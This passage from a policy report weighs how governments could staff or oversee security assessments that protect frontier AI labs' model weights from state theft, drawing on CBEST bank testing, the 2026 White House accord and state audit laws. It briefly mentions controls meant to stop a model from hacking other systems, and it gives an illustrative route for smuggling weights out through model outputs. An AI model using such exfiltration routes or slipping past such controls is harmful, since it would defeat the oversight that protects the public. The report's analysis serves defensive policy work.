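Conflicts of interest are harder to avoid because there are so few frontier labs. US officials generally may not work on matters that affect their own finances. An engineer who still owns shares in OpenAI has a financial interest in the result of OpenAI's security assessment, and arguably in Anthropic's too, because a rival's failure could help OpenAI. Barring people from assessing only their former employer would be manageable, but barring them from assessing its competitors as well could exclude most people who have recently worked at a lab, unless they sold their shares.

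In *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026), the chair of the UK House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee objects that Matt Clifford kept his job as head of ARIA, a public body that funds research, while taking a senior lobbying role at Anthropic. She asks the government whether some conflicts of interest are too serious for recusal, or staying out of certain decisions. Recusal would often come too late for a lab assessor, who may already have seen the weaknesses of a company that competes with their next employer.

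Each barrier shrinks the pool left by the others. As an invented example, suppose that half of the engineers with the right experience are citizens, a fifth of those would accept the pay, 70 percent of the remainder would complete vetting, and half of the people left have no disqualifying conflict. Only 3.5 percent would be available, or about one in 29, so a government would need to reach roughly 340 qualified engineers to hire 12. Relaxing any one barrier would enlarge the pool. The number available would double if twice as many engineers accepted the pay, or if citizenship weren't required.

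Skills also become outdated in government jobs because labs change their systems so quickly. Short tours solve this by bringing in people who have used current systems, but those people leave just as they become good at assessments. The Huawei centre's specialists found more faults as they gained experience, and a team that changes completely every two years might never improve in that way. A sensible compromise would be a permanent core of people who know state methods and run the assessments, joined by engineers on tours from industry.

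Government can offer these engineers some things a lab can't. They would work on a problem of obvious national importance and might learn from classified cases how foreign services attack. An engineer who later returned to a lab would design better defenses, even without revealing the secrets. The British institute also advertises direct influence on government, work with intelligence specialists, and freedom from pressure to ship products. These benefits may appeal most to people who have already earned enough at a lab to afford a pay cut.

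### How many people a government would need

If an assessment took 12 people eight months, the length of the longest CISA red-team test described earlier, it would require 8 person-years of work. Assessing six labs a year would require 48 person-years.

The government would have to employ more people than this, because staff also take leave, train and write reports. If they spend three-quarters of their time on assessments, the government needs 64 employees. If everyone stays for two years, it has to replace 32 a year. It would still need far fewer people than if each lab needed a team the size of the Huawei centre's.

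Each team could complete one and a half assessments a year, so four teams would have to work at once. Their members might look like this:

| Specialists | In each team | In four teams |
|---|---|---|
| Engineers who know machine-learning infrastructure | 3 | 12 |
| Specialists in the security of AI chips | 2 | 8 |
| Testers who know how state services attack | 4 | 16 |
| Counterintelligence and staff vetting | 1 | 4 |
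| Secure buildings and shielding | 1 | 4 |
| Supply chains | 1 | 4 |
| Total | 12 | 48 |

Suppose a government fills all 48 posts but finds only two chip specialists, and gives the other six chip jobs to people who know ordinary networks. It then has only one complete team, so it can assess one and a half labs a year instead of six. On this reasoning, scarce skills matter more than headcount, because two more chip specialists would double the number of labs it can assess, while ten more network specialists would not increase it.

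The reasoning depends on every specialist staying for the whole assessment, which may be unnecessary. If each of six labs needs two chip specialists for two months, the total is 24 person-months, which two people could just about cover in a year by moving from team to team. Sharing specialists would largely remove the shortage. A government could fill several narrow roles this way, and the reserve in NSPM-11 would be a natural place to find people.

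Unlike the other specialists, the infrastructure engineers and the testers have to work together throughout. An engineer might notice that a training job writes checkpoints to a temporary storage system, and a tester would then work out how a foreign service could reach it. They would repeat this for each new system they discovered. These two groups make up 28 of the 48 posts, so a few visiting experts could not do their work, and the number of staff does matter.

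One person doesn't have to master both AI and security. Horizon calls people with expertise in both extremely scarce, but says that specialists in one field are just as needed if they are willing to learn the other quickly. Pairing an engineer with a tester is a reasonable substitute, provided that each can tell the other what they know. Because the tester's knowledge may be classified, the rarest recruit is probably an experienced machine-learning engineer with a high-level clearance, and ordinary security courses for existing staff won't produce one.

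### Can governments hire them?

The British institute is the best evidence that governments can recruit these specialists. It built a technical staff of more than 100 in about three years, on salaries that a leading lab could easily beat. Based on the estimate of 48 person-years, a body assessing six labs would need roughly half to two-thirds as many people. CAISI has attracted respected specialists with less money. Recruiting a few dozen people looks achievable if governments treat the work as urgent and allow exceptions to their pay and hiring rules.

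The American record supports a more pessimistic answer. Homeland Security took seven years to open a special hiring system, and agencies rarely check whether such schemes work. The government then cut CISA's staff and went through two CAISI leaders in four months. In June, Horizon reported that the Office of the National Cyber Director, a White House office of a few dozen people that helps coordinate AI security policy, had also recently lost some of its AI staff. Specialists deciding whether to leave a lab for two years in government will therefore consider whether the office will last that long.

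Good specialists may also find that officials ignore them. Transformer reports that CAISI seems to have tested one frontier model days before it went offline, but its evaluations apparently had little influence on the decision. People who accept lower pay to make a difference have less reason to stay if officials keep ignoring their work.

There is better evidence that governments can recruit machine-learning experts than that they can recruit them to judge defenses against weight theft. The British institute hired people to do research on models, often without the highest clearances. The missing step is to put some of them on a team with intelligence specialists and have that team examine a real lab. Britain has the better recruiting record, but most frontier labs are American, and a US agency might not show a British team the secrets needed for the job. The British and American institutes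 already run joint tests of AI models, according to NIST, so they have some experience of sharing specialists' work.

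## Private testers working to government rules

A government that cannot hire enough specialists could leave the testing to private firms. Officials would write the rules, approve the testers and read the results, and the company being tested would pay. Britain has tested its largest financial firms this way since 2014 under CBEST, a scheme the Bank of England runs with another regulator, the Financial Conduct Authority. In 2026, AI developers also began hiring outside assessors, under much looser rules.

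### How a CBEST test runs

A test usually begins with a letter from the regulator, although a firm can also ask to be tested. According to the Bank of England's *CBEST Implementation Guide*, the firm has 40 working days to respond. It then forms a control group of a few senior people, who manage the test and keep it secret from the rest of the staff. They can pause the test if the attack might damage a system.

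The regulator picks services to test whose disruption could threaten the financial system, the firm or its customers. The firm proposes the computer systems those services depend on. The two sides then agree on what the attackers should try to achieve, such as stealing information or shutting a system down. The attackers target live systems unless there is a legal or ethical obstacle.

The firm also hires two accredited companies. The first studies the firm as an attacker would, looking for leaked documents and exposed machines, and works out which groups are likely to target it. To save time, the firm tells this company some things a real attacker would have to discover. The first company then writes attack scenarios based on real cases. The second company turns the scenarios into a plan, presents it to the regulator and carries out the attack.

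| Phase | Indicative length | At a bank | A possible equivalent at an AI lab |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initiation | 6 weeks | Agree on services, systems and targets, and hire the testers | List every place that holds the weights, and create a dummy file to steal |
| Threat intelligence | 10 weeks | Profile likely attackers and write scenarios | Write scenarios such as a bribed cloud administrator |
| Penetration testing | 14 weeks | Attack live systems and assess how well the defenders respond | Try to get the dummy file out unnoticed |
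| Closure | 4 weeks | Agree on a repair plan, which the regulator then supervises | Close the routes that worked, and test them again |

The phases add up to 34 weeks, but the average test takes about 9 to 12 months. A lab could move its weights to new hardware in that time, so the test results might describe systems the lab no longer uses.

CBEST rules require considering a malicious employee and a compromised supplier in every test, and the testers may start with a real employee's account and computer. At a lab, this would show what a recruited engineer could steal, but not whether the lab would have noticed the recruitment. Physical attacks may fall outside the test.

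Two features of CBEST would need to change to cover weight theft. First, it starts from services whose disruption would cause harm. Stealing weights disrupts no service, so a version for labs would have to start from the weights themselves. Second, the threat picture comes mostly from a private company, so the scenarios rest on evidence that such a company can obtain. The regulator reviews the scenarios and checks that the firm being tested has joined a free warning service run by the NCSC. The Bank of England wants the scenarios to reflect what is probable, not everything that is theoretically possible. That makes sense for a bank, but it would leave out much of what matters about an OC5 attacker, whose best methods have never become public.

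### Who accredits the testers and what supervisors see

Testers must have accreditation from the Bank and belong to CREST, a membership body for cybersecurity companies. CREST sets exams for the people who lead threat intelligence work and simulated attacks, and these people must sign off all major activities and documents. The regulators reviewed CREST's accreditation process and added requirements for finance. This let them build on an existing profession with its own exams and code of conduct.

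The tested firm chooses and pays the testers, which gives them a reason to please it. The Bank of England says a firm might try to rig a test by keeping vulnerable systems out of scope, warning its security staff, altering the reports or pressing the testers for a good result. Testers must report such behavior to the regulator, and the firm must report testers who manipulate the process or use unqualified staff. These duties help, but testers would have to report a client that may hire them again.

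The regulator's team includes cyber specialists as well as ordinary supervisors. According to the Bank of England's *CBEST Threat Intelligence-Led Assessments*, the regulator follows the test from planning to repair and uses the reports to form its own view of the firm's security. It can ask for drafts as well as final reports, but the firm must first remove names, network addresses, configuration details and other sensitive information that the regulator does not need.

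This rule reduces the damage if someone breaks into the regulator, a danger shown by the 2024 intrusion into CISA's chemical security tool. It would be harder to apply to an AI lab, because a supervisor needs some of the details to judge the result. A supervisor who reads that a lab's egress limit held, but not how the lab set it, can't tell whether the limit would protect a smaller version of the model.

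### What the latest tests found

The Bank of England's *2025 CBEST Thematic* (2025) covers 13 tests, in which the attackers used 469 successful tactics, an average of 36 per test. They exploited unpatched systems, weak passwords, passwords in spreadsheets and help desks that did not check who was calling. Some firms separated important systems poorly or were bad at detecting data leaving their networks.

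Highly capable state attackers were among those the testers imitated most often. But a competent criminal group could exploit most of the published weaknesses, so the findings don't show how well the testers can imitate a state attacking a target without such weaknesses. The Bank also describes the imitated attackers as seeking disruption or money. An intelligence service trying to copy a file without leaving a trace would behave differently.

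The findings are still a good argument for testing. These were important financial firms that knew their regulator might order a simulated attack, and testers got into their systems anyway. The Bank had already stressed basic security in its 2024 guide, based on earlier tests. These results do not prove that CBEST fails to improve security, since the firms differ from year to year and nobody knows how they would have done without it.

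One critic quoted in Professional Security's *Bank of England on cyber defences* calls the tests "limited point in time assessments" and says firms also need their own continuous automated checks. The Bank worries about firms hiring the same testers each time, so it "strongly" encourages them to switch and will question those that don't. AI labs would find such a rule hard to follow, because only a few companies are able to test them.

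The scheme's clearest advantage is capacity, since private companies tested 13 institutions in one cycle without the Bank having to employ the testers.

### What the AI companies have promised

On September 29, 2026, Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and SpaceX's AI business, xAI, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, summarizes its four layers:

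- controls to monitor a model's capabilities and alignment (whether it behaves as intended), including cyber, biological and chemical risks, and to stop it from hacking other systems
- an internal team to check that the controls work
- an independent external auditor or evaluator to assess the same controls
- an independent committee of the board to oversee the work and make sure that the company fixes problems

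All four concern what a model might do. Protecting its weights from a foreign intelligence service is a different task, and Mascellino's summary does not list it among the controls. A company could ask its auditor to examine weight security too, but its promise does not require this.

The accord originally had no dates. In December the companies agreed to hire an external auditor and form the internal team by December 31, and to have minimum internal standards for the technical safety controls by January 31, 2027, according to Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*. They will also "aim" to hold a board committee meeting by January 31. The auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. They may be hired a month before the standards are ready, and because the standards are internal, each company could write the ones it is audited against.

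The promises are voluntary. President Trump called them "morally binding", but Duball reports in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that the administration announced no way to enforce them. The industry may still get common rules of its own, because Daws (2026) reports in *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force* that the director of national intelligence may let companies set up a self-regulatory body for safety and security standards. Those standards could cover weight theft, and the director's position could make it easier for the body to get intelligence about state attackers.

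OpenAI has already signed agreements with four outside assessors and presents the agreements as part of meeting the accord. The assessors include Apollo Research, Goodfire and METR, according to Mowshowitz (2026) in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. The three are known for studying how AI models behave and how they work internally, not for testing data centers against spies. Mowshowitz considers them good choices but says the arrangement falls short of chief executive Sam Altman's earlier pledge to give evaluators the same access as employees.

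An assessor with employee-level access could look for forgotten copies of the weights. But a foreign intelligence service could try to recruit the assessor, so the lab would have to vet the assessor as carefully as its own engineers.

Illinois goes further than the accord by making audits a legal duty. The law firm Morrison Foerster (2026), in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, describes the state's July law as the first to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028. California's similar law, SB 53, requires large developers to publish a safety framework that describes, among other things, how they secure unreleased weights against unauthorized transfer. If auditors in Illinois check a framework of this kind, they will cover weight security, but only by checking whether the lab does what it said it would do.

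A lab could pass such an audit and still be open to theft by a state. For example, an auditor could correctly find that Anthropic fully meets its ASL-3 standard, but that standard does not cover state attackers, so the finding would be no evidence that Anthropic could stop an OC5 operation.

| Arrangement | Legal force | Does it cover theft of weights by states? |
|---|---|---|
| External auditors, hired by December 31, 2026 | Voluntary | Not among the listed controls, though a company could add it |
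| Minimum internal standards by January 31, 2027 | Voluntary | They are for the same safety controls |
| Annual audits in Illinois from 2028 | Required by law | Possibly, if the audited framework covers weights, but with no set level of protection against states |

### The record of outside checks

Other industries have long relied on outside security checks, with mixed results. Online shops that take card payments may need regular scans by companies that the card industry has approved. Rahaman, Wang and Yao (2019), in *Security Certification in Payment Card Industry*, tested six scanners on a shopping website they had built, into which they could insert 35 known kinds of flaw. None fully followed the industry's guidelines, and scanning companies certified the site while it still had serious flaws. Of the 1,203 real shopping sites the researchers then examined, 86 percent had at least one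 fault that should have prevented certification.

A cheap automated scan is very different from a CBEST test that lasts most of a year, but the buyer's incentive is similar. A shop that only wants a certificate has little reason to pay for a scanner that finds more faults. The study also shows how an official could check testers, by giving them a system with hidden flaws and counting how many they find.

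Under FedRAMP, the program that authorizes cloud services for US government use, cloud companies hire private assessors to do the testing. Officials still have to review the results, and the program built up backlogs. Adding more private assessors doesn't shorten the wait for government review. In 2025 the program began relying more on automated evidence to speed up reviews. Such evidence works for settings that software can read, such as whether a login requires a second step, but not for deciding whether a lab's staff vetting would catch a spy.

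Desai (2026) points out in *Schellman CEO* that the AI accord does not define who qualifies as an auditor, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. One company could hire a demanding assessor and another a lenient one, and both would have kept the same promise. Desai runs a firm that sells such assessments, so stricter rules on qualifications might bring her business, but the gap she describes is real. In Federal News Network's *I audit tech companies for a living* (2026), a second auditor similarly warns that auditors who do the work properly need protection from being undercut by those who don't.

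The choice of tester can matter more than the result, because a weak team's failure to break in is almost no evidence of a strong defense. A lab that can choose its own testers has a reason to choose a weak team, and the public couldn't tell that team's "pass" from a strong team's.

Few firms are likely to have all the necessary skills. Desai distinguishes technical evaluators, who understand models and attacks on them, from assurance professionals, who know how to examine controls and evidence, and says neither background qualifies someone to assess everything. Firms can hire former intelligence officers who know the methods states use, but secrecy rules limit what those officers can tell their colleagues, and their knowledge becomes outdated after they leave government.

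### What officials would still have to understand

The Bank of England can leave simulated attacks to private testers because it already understands banking. Its supervisors know which payment systems matter and what would happen if one stopped. A government that copied the scheme for AI labs would need officials who understand the labs equally well.

Officials would need that knowledge as soon as they wrote the test. Under CBEST, the firm proposes which systems to include. At a lab, an official who did not know that training software keeps saving checkpoints might accept a list that left out the storage that holds them. The testers would then spend 14 weeks attacking the main copy of the weights while a copy that was easier to steal was out of scope. Officials would also have to name the class of attacker and decide how small a copy could be and still be worth protecting from theft.

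Choosing testers would be difficult because no established exam covers both machine-learning infrastructure and state espionage. Officials could build a practice cluster with hidden weaknesses and accredit the firms that found enough of them. The weaknesses would have to resemble those that foreign intelligence services exploit, so the designers would need to know both fields. They would also have to change the exercise often, or firms would learn to pass it without getting better at testing.

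A test report can be hard to interpret. Suppose a lab has a 1-terabyte model and caps outbound data at 10 megabits per second. At that speed, about 10.6 terabytes can leave in 14 weeks, enough for ten copies of the model. If the testers report that they failed to steal a dummy file of the same size in 14 weeks, something other than the cap must have stopped them, and an official needs to know what it was before treating the result as a pass.

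The testers may instead have hidden the data in the model's answers to customers, at 2 gigabytes a day. In 14 weeks they would have moved 196 gigabytes, about a fifth of the file, and "failed" only because the test ended. If nobody at the lab had noticed, the result would be alarming, since a state could continue for another 13 months and get the rest. An official has to know enough to ask how much data got out, how fast and whether anyone saw it.

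### A smaller demand or a postponed one

Overseeing private testers takes far fewer people than doing the tests. If two officials followed each eight-month assessment from start to finish, six labs a year would need 8 person-years of oversight, compared with the 48 estimated earlier for government teams. Allowing for leave and training, that means about 11 employees instead of 64. Private firms can also pay higher salaries than a government can, and they can use the same specialists for other clients between assessments. Much of the work at a lab is ordinary engineering, such as checking network separation. Officials can spot gaps in a report, such as a failure to cover backups, without being able to repeat every step themselves.

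The officials could also make up for gaps in their own knowledge by ordering two firms to test the same lab separately, asking about every difference between the reports, and requiring testers to state which methods they did not try. CBEST shows that a regulator can run such a process for years and publish findings that embarrass the industry it supervises.

However, the 11 employees would have to be some of the hardest people to recruit. Like a government test team, each pair would need an infrastructure engineer and a specialist in state attacks, both with clearances. Generalists could manage the schedule and collect the documents, but they would know less than the lab and the testers. Desai describes a developer that disputes a finding or pushes to narrow the scope. The assessor has to stand firm, but when two expert companies disagree about whether a route to the weights is realistic,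 someone in government has to decide which one is right.

Britain's experience with Huawei supports this view. The evaluation centre did most of the testing, but the NCSC's own specialists had to understand Huawei's products well enough to direct the work and challenge the company's engineers.

Private testing therefore reduces the number of experts a government needs much more than the expertise each one needs. For attackers up to OC3, it is probably worth using now, because private testers know how criminals work and officials can compare their results with a large public record of attacks. For OC5, the state would also have to give the testers secret intelligence about foreign methods, or accept a test that leaves those methods out. The same few officials would have to decide what to share and judge whether the testers had used it properly.
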